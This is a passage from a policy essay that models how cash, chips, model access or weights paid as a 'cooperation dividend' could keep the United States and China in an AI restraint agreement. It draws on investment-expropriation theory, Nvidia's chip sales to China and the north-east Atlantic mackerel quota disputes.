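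Some sharing of power could still help, because the leader may also be tempted to cheat. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning an open race, but an 80% chance if it signs an agreement and then cheats first. The open race is worth about 0.95 to it and cheating is worth 1.08. A lasting agreement is worth something in between, so the leader would like one but could not be trusted to keep it. The laggard's chance of winning if it cheats first is 60%. If the leader hands over enough chips to lower its own chance from cheating first to 72% and raise the laggard's to 68%, neither gains by cheating. If it hands over so many that the laggard's chance passes 74%, the laggard would cheat instead.

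Aarne and Petrie suggest that concessions might also have to go from the laggard to the leader. A leader with an 80% chance of winning might refuse a deal that treated both sides equally, and the laggard could then offer it something to make cooperation worth more. In the example, that offer would have to be worth more than 0.08. Concessions in this direction would carry less risk of equipping a laggard to break out.

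They also compare two ways of using the special chips. With verification, the chips report what they have done but do not prevent anything, so a state can break the rules suddenly. Its rival can respond just as quickly, which keeps the first cheat's chance of winning close to half. With built-in rules, the chips block forbidden work. If one state secretly found a way round the rules, it would race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked.

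Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases. The exception is a world in which a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, because the rival would learn of the breach too late to respond. In April 2025 they did not think this particularly plausible. But on Forethought's figures, a dash under Plan A would take less than a day by 2040. A dividend that adds chips every year could therefore shorten the dash until verification can no longer protect the agreement.

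### Which rewards are safest

The ranking below orders rewards by how much they add to a recipient's breakout capacity, from least to most. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, and the order could change depending on the recipient's existing strengths.

| Reward | How it could help a breakout | What the recipient keeps after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Hardly at all | Results already shared |
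| Cash or a share of revenue | Pays for chips and engineers | Money already received |
| Use of a model on the provider's machines | Helps with research, and its answers can train other models | Work already done |
| Chips restricted to running approved models | Adds computing power if the limits fail | The chips, if they still work |
| Advanced training methods | Saves years of research | Everything it has learnt |
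| Model weights | Gives a ready-made model to build on | The weights |
| Unrestricted chips | Speeds up both research and training | The chips |

Paying the dividend in cash is safer than paying it in chips only while the recipient cannot easily buy chips with the money. China has trouble buying the best American chips, but it could spend the money on its own chip industry. A payment of 20% of AI's value would cover much of the cost.

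Hosted access also becomes riskier as AI improves. Models already write software, and a better one might help engineers in a secret laboratory design a forbidden successor. So if an access dividend grows with AI's value, its k could grow too. The provider could refuse suspicious requests, but it would struggle to tell ordinary programming from part of a secret project. Kokotajlo says Chinese developers already learn from American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

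Limits on use could make chips a safer reward. Kokotajlo proposes separate data centres for serving customers, with connections between chips slow enough to make training a new model there extremely inefficient, while customers could still get answers. Chips could also need a signed licence to keep running, so a government could not claim they had gone missing and then use them in secret. Another option is a chip that locks unless it can confirm it is near an approved location.

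Aarne and Petrie warn that one flaw in the chips' software might let a state unlock a very large number of them at once. Limits on use can also make the dividend less valuable. Suppose unrestricted chips have a k of 2, so each state needs a dividend worth 60% of V. If limits halve the chips' value to the recipient but cut k to 0.5, a dividend worth 24% is enough. Those chips would be worth 48% without the limits, which is less than 60%, so the payer can hand over fewer chips. If the limits cut k only to 1, the payer has to supply as many chips as it would without them.

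## Could either side rely on the payments continuing?

A chip that stops working without a signed licence protects the payer against a breakout. It also lets the payer shut down the recipient's hospitals and factories during a dispute over tariffs. The recipient has to trust the payer not to do this, and to keep paying as the bill grows.

### The payer's growing bill

In the model above, a dividend of 20% of AI's value costs the payer 20 in year 0, 152 in year 5 and 1,153 in year 10. The payer saves that much by missing one payment, so its temptation to stop grows as fast as the recipient's temptation to cheat.

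Whether the payer keeps paying depends on what it gets in return. Let m be the yearly worth of the recipient's restraint to the payer, as a share of V, and suppose the recipient goes back to unrestricted development the year after a missed payment. By stopping, the payer saves s once and loses the difference between m and s in every later year. It does better to keep paying if

m ≥ s/(δg).

With s at 20% and δg at 0.75, the payer will keep paying only if restraint is worth at least 27% of V to it every year. A payer that valued restraint at exactly 20% of V would stop at once, because it would save this year's payment and lose nothing later.

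The value of restraint also has to grow with V. If it stays at 100 a year, the payment exceeds it in year 4, when a fifth of V is 101. Both states could foresee this, so the agreement might unravel from the start. Fear of AI may keep m high, since more powerful AI is more dangerous in a rival's hands. But a government that became confident in its own safety research might value restraint less just when the payments were largest.

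The less a recipient trusts the payments to continue, the larger those payments must be to keep it from cheating, and larger payments give the payer more reason to stop.

| Yearly chance, in the recipient's view, that payments stop | Share the recipient needs | What restraint must be worth to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% of V | 27% of V |
| 10% | 29% | 39% |
| 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 33% | 60% | 80% |

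### What can hold a payer to its word

Companies that invest abroad have the same worry, because a foreign government can seize a factory once it is running. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990; final version 1994), Thomas and Worrall modelled what might stop the government. Each year the company decides how much to invest, and the government then decides how much of the output to keep. The government can take everything, but the company will then never invest again. A state receiving a dividend is in the company's position, because it gives up its own AI development first and then depends on another government to pay.

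In one of the paper's examples, the efficient investment is 1 a year. It produces 4 in good years, which are half of all years, and nothing in bad ones. The most generous deal the company can afford lets the government keep 2 in a good year. The company keeps the other 2, which covers its costs for one good year and one bad one. If the government seized everything in a good year, it would gain an extra 2 immediately but lose an average of 1 a year from then on. With a discount factor of two-thirds, that lost income is worth exactly 2, so the government gains nothing by breaking the deal. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 1, and the paper's formulas imply that the company can safely invest only 44% of the efficient amount.

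The promise of future gains can make a government keep its word, but a company that doubts the government should put less at risk. Thomas and Worrall mention a Canadian oil sands project that Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 and later resumed in six separate stages, to make sure the incentives were still there. China could likewise wind down its frontier programme in stages as the United States built up a record of paying. But whatever China kept in reserve would also be breakout capacity, which the United States would want eliminated.

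The timing of payments creates another conflict. In the model, the company offers the government little at first and more later, because the government is the one tempted to break the deal. The company's own expected returns fall over time. Ray advised paying a recipient later because the recipient might cheat. Under a restraint agreement, both sides are tempted to cheat, so both would need to be paid later, but the same money cannot go to both.

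The government's promise fails if everyone knows which year will be the last, because the deal then unravels as a restraint agreement would. The promise also weakens if the two sides would renegotiate after a seizure. In another of Thomas and Worrall's examples, full investment needs a discount factor of 0.5 if the company would stay away forever, but about 0.71 if the two sides could renegotiate. Similarly, Beijing might prefer a smaller dividend to a race after a missed payment, and Washington would know this before it decided whether to pay.

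Governments have a mixed record of honoring deals with foreign investors. Governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their holdings between 1960 and 1976, but those holdings were only about 4% of the value of foreign investment in those countries. Thomas and Worrall found no major seizures in the decade after 1978. A government can also take more without seizing anything. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, when companies could hardly move their platforms. A payer under an AI agreement could similarly keep paying while narrowing the definition of AI revenue or delaying access to the newest model.

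### When the payer no longer needs the deal

These incentives work only while the recipient's restraint is worth something to the payer. If the payer gained a decisive advantage, the recipient could resume development without threatening the payer. Then m would fall to zero, and the payer could keep the whole dividend at no risk.

This could happen without any cheating. The permitted models might help the payer more than expected, or the agreement might lead to superintelligence on a schedule, with one country better placed to use it. If both sides knew the date, that year would act as a final year. If the recipient thought there was a one-in-five chance of this every year, it would need 40% of V instead of 20%, as in the table. It would need even more if it expected to lose its independence as well as its income.

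A promise to share wealth after one side has won is therefore the least reliable kind of dividend. Shares bought under Open Global Investment would have the same weakness, since they would depend on the winner continuing to respect them. The winner might do so out of decency, or because its own courts and voters insisted, but the loser could not force it to. A recipient is safer with assets it already holds, such as chips on its own territory, but these are also the most useful for a breakout, so the payer would be reluctant to hand them over.

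### Living on supplied AI

A recipient that comes to depend on the payments can end up worse off than if it had never received them. Suppose supplied AI is worth 24 a year to China. In the first year, Chinese companies could switch to their own models within a week, and China would lose about 24 from a cut-off. Ten years later, hospitals and factories have built their systems around the American model, and China would lose 60 from a sudden cut-off while they rebuilt. China would then have more reason to keep the agreement. But the United States could also threaten a cut-off in disputes over Taiwan or trade, and China might make any concession it considered less harmful than losing 60.

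Abecassis and colleagues describe this as a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI lets the supplier copy its data, hold back the best models, worsen the terms of trade or cut off service. The country also imports whatever values the developer trained into the models. A country that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. The danger of dependency is greatest in government services, because citizens cannot switch to another tax office or public health system if its supplier fails.

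Their warning is mainly for middle powers. The dilemma is milder for China, which has good models of its own and would still have AI if it refused a dividend. American companies can also depend on China, since Abecassis and colleagues note that American start-ups increasingly use Chinese models. But anyone can download these models, so Beijing cannot cut off the copies already in use.

Companies, like governments, can withdraw access. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or in other places where it does not sell. The rule applied wherever the companies operated, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore lost access too. Anthropic said such companies might have to share data with their home governments or help their armed forces. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would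 cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

The customers had not broken any agreement, and nothing they did could have restored their access while their ownership stayed the same. If access were a cooperation dividend, this would be a serious flaw, because a company that had never signed the treaty could take away a complying state's reward. To prevent this, Washington would have to require American developers to keep serving China, even when the developers thought it dangerous.

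Cutting off a state's payments also means the payer can no longer threaten to do so. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka for nationalising American oil companies' facilities. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had no more aid to lose. A payer that stopped the whole AI dividend over a trade dispute could no longer use it to deter a breakout. It could instead reserve the cut-off for breaches of the agreement and reduce the payments in steps.

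### Nvidia's chips in China

The nearest real case is the sale of American AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip much weaker than its best, to satisfy American export rules. The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said then that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August, President Trump agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.

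Little came of the 15% arrangement. By late August, Fortune (2025) reported, the government had still not published a regulation to put it into effect, and Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if political obstacles cleared. But Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the results, out of total revenue of $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

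After a summit with President Xi in 2025, Trump then said that approved Chinese customers could buy a better chip, the H200. In January 2026 the US government began to consider applications one by one (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

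This time Beijing limited the imports. In July a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance does not seem to explain the low exports, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. When deliveries began, Chinese buyers had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company.

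By early November, about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials reportedly wanted the companies to train models on the American chips and run them on Chinese ones.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

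The US government had just tightened its own rules. Data centres outside the US now need an American licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This may cover some of the chips that Beijing had told its companies to keep abroad. BIS (2026), the export control bureau, said the rule would stop customers from getting round existing restrictions. But the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), also saw the influence of the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales and had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

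In about 20 months, Washington blocked one chip, allowed it for a fee, allowed a better one for a larger fee and then restricted the use of such chips abroad. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that American supply depends on who has influence in Washington at the time. The episode also suggests that a government may turn down useful technology to avoid depending on it, even when its companies want it. Chinese companies' demand for H200s was strong, although Bessent had said that Chinese buyers were ordering few. A server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times the price a year earlier.

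China also still depends on American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Beijing seems to be limiting its reliance on American chips where it can and accepting it elsewhere. It may also be protecting Chinese chipmakers, which would give it a reason to restrict imports even if the supplier were perfectly reliable.

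The case is much weaker evidence about whether a cooperation dividend could work. China promised no restraint in exchange for the chips, so its access to them did not depend on honouring an agreement. Its companies paid full price, and Washington took a cut. Beijing might respond differently to free or discounted chips that came with guarantees. But if it is this cautious about hardware it can keep, it would probably be more cautious about a service that Washington could end within hours.

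### What protection would cost

Most protections against an unfair cut-off also shield the recipient from a fair one. In the simplest version of the model, a cheating state has to lose payments worth 20% of V. If its protections mean it would lose only half of its dividend, the dividend must be 40% of V. If it would lose only a third, the dividend must be 60%.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if they answer to different governments, since Washington can stop all American companies with one rule. Suppose the United States, a European project and a Japanese one each supplied a third of the dividend. The recipient would then lose only a third if the United States cut it off. But if the other two kept supplying a state that had broken the agreement, the dividend would have to be three times as large to have the same deterrent effect. Abecassis and colleagues see a similar effect inside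 a joint programme, where members with different interests would find it harder to withhold technology from everyone else.

The suppliers could promise to act together once they agreed that a breach had occurred. If this took a year longer than it would take one government, the required share would rise from 20% to about 27%. That is a small increase in return for protection against one supplier acting in anger, but a year is far too long if a breakout takes weeks.

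Local hosting protects the recipient from a sudden interruption. But if the installed system kept providing half of the dividend's value after a breach, each state would again need 40%. A remote shutoff switch would restore the payer's leverage, but also the recipient's fear of being cut off. Chinese officials raised this concern about Nvidia's H20 chip, even though Nvidia denied that it had such a switch.

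Payment in advance ensures that the recipient never holds back for a year without being paid, but it also leaves the recipient with less to lose by cheating. With a 20% share, all the later payments are worth 60 in year 0, equal to the temptation to cheat. If the recipient already has year 1's payment, the rest are worth only 45, so it would gain by cheating.

A deposit would preserve more leverage. The payer could place a year's dividend with a third party, which would pass it to the recipient if the payer stopped paying and return it if the recipient cheated. Stopping would then save the payer nothing in the first year, and the recipient could not take the money and break out. But both states would have to trust somebody to decide who had broken the agreement first. They would also need a safe place for the money. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves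 after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept a bank in New York or Brussels.

If each state supplies something the other needs, each has something to withhold. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on these metals, then suspended the controls as part of a trade truce. If the United States provided AI while China provided minerals and equipment for data centres, each would have a reason not to interrupt the other's supply.

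Mutual supply would also protect a side that cheated. Suppose China would lose 60 from a cut-off and the United States would lose 40 from China's retaliation. The United States would still respond to a breakout that threatened a much larger loss, but it might ignore a secret training run that seemed likely to cause a loss of 10, and China could repeat the offence. Mutual supply also protects both sides only while each needs what the other provides. If better AI helped American companies find substitutes for Chinese minerals while Chinese hospitals still ran on American models, China would be back in the one-sided dependence it had tried to avoid.

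## How would the gains be divided, and redivided?

The two states are equals in the model above, but one would probably have more to gain by cheating. With δg at 0.75, a state keeps the agreement if its dividend is at least a/3, where a is the one-off gain from cheating as a share of V, the yearly value of AI. A leader that could gain 0.9V by cheating therefore needs 30% of V each year, while a follower that could gain only 0.3V needs 10%.

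Suppose cooperation yields 50% of V for the leader and the follower to share. The leader needs at least 30% of V and the follower at least 10%, so the agreement would hold if the leader got anything from 30% to 40%. If the follower then catches up and could also gain 0.9V, it too needs 30%, and no split works because together they need 60%.

The room for agreement runs out before that, when the follower's possible gain reaches 0.6V. The follower then needs 20%, so the only workable division is 30% for the leader and 20% for the follower. This assumes the leader is as tempted to cheat as before, but with a closer rival it might have less to gain by cheating. If both could gain 0.6V, each would need 20%, leaving 10% to spare.

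### Who gets what is left over

The share of the spare 10% that a state can claim depends partly on its outside option, which is what it can expect without an agreement. Suppose V is 100, and in a race the leader would expect 30 a year and the follower 10, after allowing for the danger. With an agreement they have 90 between them instead of 40, so the agreement adds 50.

The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers would divide such a gain so that the product of their separate gains is as large as possible. If both value money in the same way, they split the gain equally, because an equal split gives the largest product (25 × 25 is 625, for example, while 40 × 10 is 400). The leader would end up with 55 and the follower with 35. The leader gets more because it would have done better than the follower without a deal.

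But the leader needs a dividend of 30 to keep the agreement, so it would break an agreement that gave it 25. Among the divisions that both states would keep, the product is largest when the leader gets 30 and the follower gets 20. Nash's rule therefore gives the whole spare 10% to the follower, though a leader that bargained harder might get some or all of it.

Outside options also give both states a reason to keep building while they negotiate. Suppose the leader adds data centres and raises its outside option from 30 to 40. The agreement now adds only 40, of which the leader still needs 30. The leader ends up with 70 instead of 60, while the follower gets 20 instead of 30. That is only just enough for a deal, and if either state built any more, no deal would work.

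### Holding out for better terms

Patient states find an agreement easier to keep, but they may take longer to reach one. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two states that would each accept either of two deals but disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give way, and both lose by waiting. Once one gives in, both have to keep the deal, though each could gain for a while by cheating.

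A state that cares more about the future has more to lose by cheating. It also has more to gain by holding out for better terms, because it will enjoy them for longer and a year's delay matters less to it. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one. In the slowest outcome the model allows, states take on average just under two months to agree if their discount factor is 0.5, about 11 months if it is 0.9, and about ten years if it is 0.99.

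Growth lengthens the delay, as patience does. If everything at stake grew by half each year, as it roughly would with an indexed dividend, the delay would rise from just under two months to about four.

Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. On Fearon's reading, Washington accepted a costly arms race because it expected better terms later. Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders now expect their position to improve with time. If American leaders expected the same for their own side, the two governments could put off an agreement that both wanted.

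A deadline can help governments reach agreement sooner. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, they made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Governments would also have less reason to hold out for better terms in an AI agreement meant to last only a few years, but a known end date could lead them to abandon it early.

Fearon accepts that complexity and domestic politics also delay many negotiations. The model is also restrictive because it allows only two deals. If states could propose any compromise, and each knew how much the other wanted one, they would typically settle at once. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows how much the other wants a compromise, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

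### When the follower is catching up

A division that suits both states today can also fail because of what one of them expects to happen next. Political scientists explain some wars this way. A state that is losing its lead may attack while still ahead, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to demand more after growing stronger.

Suppose AI yields 10 a year forever and both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 100 today. By racing now, the leader could secure 60 and the follower 20, while accidents and waste would destroy the other 20. If the leader waits a year, the follower could then secure 50 by racing, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. The most it can offer the leader is this year's 10 plus the remaining 50 from next year on, which is worth 45 today, for a total of 55. The leader can get 60 by racing, so it races, even though the two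 states together lose 20.

If the follower could secure only 40 the next year, its best offer would be worth 64, and the leader would accept. A peaceful division becomes impossible when the discounted rise in what the follower could seize exceeds what a race would destroy. It is therefore safer if the follower catches up over several years rather than all at once.

A dividend paid in chips or training methods could cause such a shift. Plan A would sharply reduce the American lead in computing power. Forethought would prefer a version that preserved more of the present balance, but catching up is a large part of what the plan offers China.

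Some prizes, such as being first to build superintelligence, can't be divided. The two states could avoid the danger of racing for it by drawing lots, with each state's odds equal to its chance of winning the race. But nobody could make the loser accept the result.

### Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

European governments have spent well over a decade trying to redivide the mackerel catch. In the late 2000s large numbers of mackerel spread north-west into Icelandic and Faroese waters. Iceland and the Faroe Islands claimed more of the catch, and the countries with established quotas resisted. The Nordic Page's *Norway and the EU agree to continue talks in the mackerel negotiations* (2013) reported that Norway's fisheries minister and the EU's fisheries commissioner had met to discuss the negotiations, which then involved Norway, the EU, Iceland and the Faroe Islands. *North Atlantic Mackerel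 Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six parties, the earlier four plus the United Kingdom and Greenland.

Without an agreement that covered everyone, governments set their own quotas, which together were too high. Since 2010 catches have averaged 39% above scientific advice, according to ICES (2025), the international body that issues it. By 2025 the mackerel stock was so low that ICES recommended a 70% cut. Blue Marine Foundation's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse* reported a recommended limit of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, compared with an expected catch of 755,143 tonnes in 2025.

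Four of the six then made a deal without the EU and Greenland. The Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) set a limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, about 72% above the advice. After transfers among themselves, the four divided 79.45% of it:

- The United Kingdom took 30.55%.
- Norway took 26.40%.
- The Faroe Islands took 12.00%.
- Iceland took 10.50%.

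According to the trade publication World Fishing, the EU fishing industry said the remainder was too small to cover the EU's claim and that the deal rewarded countries for having set their own quotas in the past. The Scottish minister Mairi Gougeon defended the deal in World Fishing, saying the coastal states would now fish about 107.5% of the limit, rather than the almost 118% they would have fished without it.

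The EU held back on its own only briefly. It began 2026 with a provisional mackerel quota that followed the scientific advice (European Commission, *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities*, 2025). By the end of March it had adopted the four countries' looser target, according to FiskerForum's *EU lifts mackerel quotas* (2026).

Russia, which was not part of the deal, gave itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the limit. In August the other fishing powers capped its catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred their own ships from refuelling boats that exceeded it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

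The stock has since improved. ICES doubled its recommended limit to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, but the industry was still asking for a deal among all the coastal states (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). Even the higher limit would require an 11% cut in catches (Lecourrier.vn, 2026, *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique*), which implies a catch of roughly 400,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice the original advice.

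Atlantic yellowfin tuna is a similar case to mackerel. The countries that fish for it again failed to agree on shares in November 2026, after exceeding the total limit for 12 years in a row (Bylett, 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*).

If past catches help determine future shares, a government has a reason to catch more before the talks. Two AI powers would have a similar reason to build chips if they expected computing power to determine their dividends. The fishing states have had time to argue over shares because overfishing does not give any of them a decisive advantage and the stock can recover. If talks over AI shares broke down, the two powers might not get another chance to negotiate.

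### Could Washington and Beijing accept the same terms?

Friedman doubts that any division would satisfy both governments. Plan A would give China access to American research, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Inspectors could check that both sides complied, but that would not make the division acceptable to either.

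In the example above, this would be like a leader needing 30% and a follower needing 25% when there is only 50% to share. Friedman does not show that the real numbers are like that. If both governments came to see a race as much more dangerous, cooperation would be worth more and each might settle for less. Friedman cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

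In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn makes a different objection, that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying data centres. 1a3orn contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce results other than those raw power would dictate.

1a3orn doubts that the gap is an oversight, because a procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing. The two could deadlock if only they voted, and if other countries voted too, either power might be outvoted on a matter it considered vital.

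Kokotajlo, who defended case-by-case bargaining, replied that the authors had debated how much structure to propose and still thought they had chosen well. He invited critics to suggest something better and said the authors would gladly adopt it if it worked.

1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite threat to their economies in order to reduce a much vaguer danger from AI. A country that depended less on chips than its rival might destroy both sides' data centres to gain an advantage. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who disagree with each other, to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous.

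This objection matters for dividends even if governments reject Plan A's threats. A dispute over shares would probably arise whenever AI changed what one side could gain by leaving. Without a procedure for changing the shares, a state could get a larger one only by threatening to leave, and its rival would have to guess whether the threat was serious.

They also disagree about how badly China needs a deal. 1a3orn notes that China leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and may not expect an eight-month lag in AI to be decisive. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up or did not see a short lag as dangerous, but says the United States would then have more reason to want one. China would also have a better outside option, so it could ask for a larger share of the gains.

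### Other claims on the money

The two governments would have to share the gain with others. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU have their own interests and bargaining power, as do the countries that would host data centres. Some make chips or the machines that produce them. They could ask for access to AI, security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits.

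AI companies, cloud providers and equipment makers would have claims too. In the United States the laboratories and data centres are private property, so their owners could sue over a dividend that took part of their revenue, or lobby against it. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against an order to destroy data centres.

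These claims could use up everything the two main parties have to spare. If other countries took 4% of V and companies kept another 7%, the 50% in the example would shrink to 39%. The leader and follower need at least 40% between them, so the agreement would fail.

Refusing to pay a third country could also backfire. Russia claimed more than a fifth of the mackerel limit from outside the deal, and the others could respond only by restricting its boats. A chip-making country left out of an AI agreement could sell chips to anyone who wanted to break the agreement. The two powers would have to weigh what they would pay to include that country against the damage it could do from outside.

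### Rules for changing the shares

The parties could fix the shares permanently, adjust them by a formula, or agree to renegotiate them at set dates. To compare these options, suppose the follower's possible gain from cheating rises from 0.3V to 0.6V over three years and then stays there, while the leader's remains at 0.9V. The formula in the table gives each state the minimum it needs and splits the rest equally.

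| Year | Share the follower needs | Fixed shares (leader, follower) | Shares under the formula (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35%, 15% | 35%, 15% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 35%, 15% | 33.3%, 16.7% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 35%, 15%: too little for the follower | 31.7%, 18.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 35%, 15%: too little for the follower | 30%, 20% |

If the shares stay at their year 1 levels, the agreement fails in year 2, and it might fail sooner if both states saw this coming. They could set the shares at 30% and 20% from the start, which would work in every year. The leader would have to give up the spare 10% while it was still far ahead, and it would have no margin if its own temptation rose. But the states would argue about shares only once, and neither could improve its terms later by building more.

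The formula works in every year too, but nobody can directly measure a state's temptation to cheat. The parties would have to use a proxy, such as computing power or revenue, and each could try to influence it. Intelsat based its shares on use of the satellites, which a member could raise only by sending more traffic. The mackerel states want scientists to update a report every year on where the fish are, partly as a basis for quotas. A government can build data centres more easily than it can draw fish into its waters, so a formula for AI would be safer if it ignored chips built beyond the agreed limit.

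A cap on yearly changes would prevent sudden shifts. The four mackerel states have asked ICES to assess a rule that would limit yearly changes in the total catch limit to a 20% cut or a 25% increase, as long as the stock is healthy. If an AI agreement applied the same cap to dividends, a follower with 15% of V could receive at most 18.75% the next year. That is enough in the example, but a breakthrough could raise the follower's temptation much faster.

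Scheduled renegotiation can respond to events that no formula anticipated. In the example, the parties would have to renegotiate by year 2, so a review every five years would come too late. But frequent reviews would give each state more chances to hold out for better terms, and a reason to build up its strength beforehand. The mackerel deal runs until the end of 2028, after which any party can leave with 12 months' notice. A year's notice would do little for an AI agreement if a state could break out in weeks, because a state planning to do so would not give notice.

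The parties would also have to decide what happens if a review of the shares ends without agreement. If the old shares continued, whichever state they favoured could refuse to change them. If all payments stopped, both states would want to settle quickly, but until they did, neither would have a dividend to lose by cheating. They could keep paying most of each dividend and have a third party hold the rest until they agreed.

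Friedman suggests starting with narrow obligations and concessions that either side can reverse, with third parties to settle disputes. For dividends, this could mean using a formula for small changes and holding a review when the formula would move either state's share by more than, say, five percentage points. But no rule for dividing 50% of V can satisfy two states that need 60%. They would have to make cooperation more valuable or cheating less attractive, for example by detecting it sooner.
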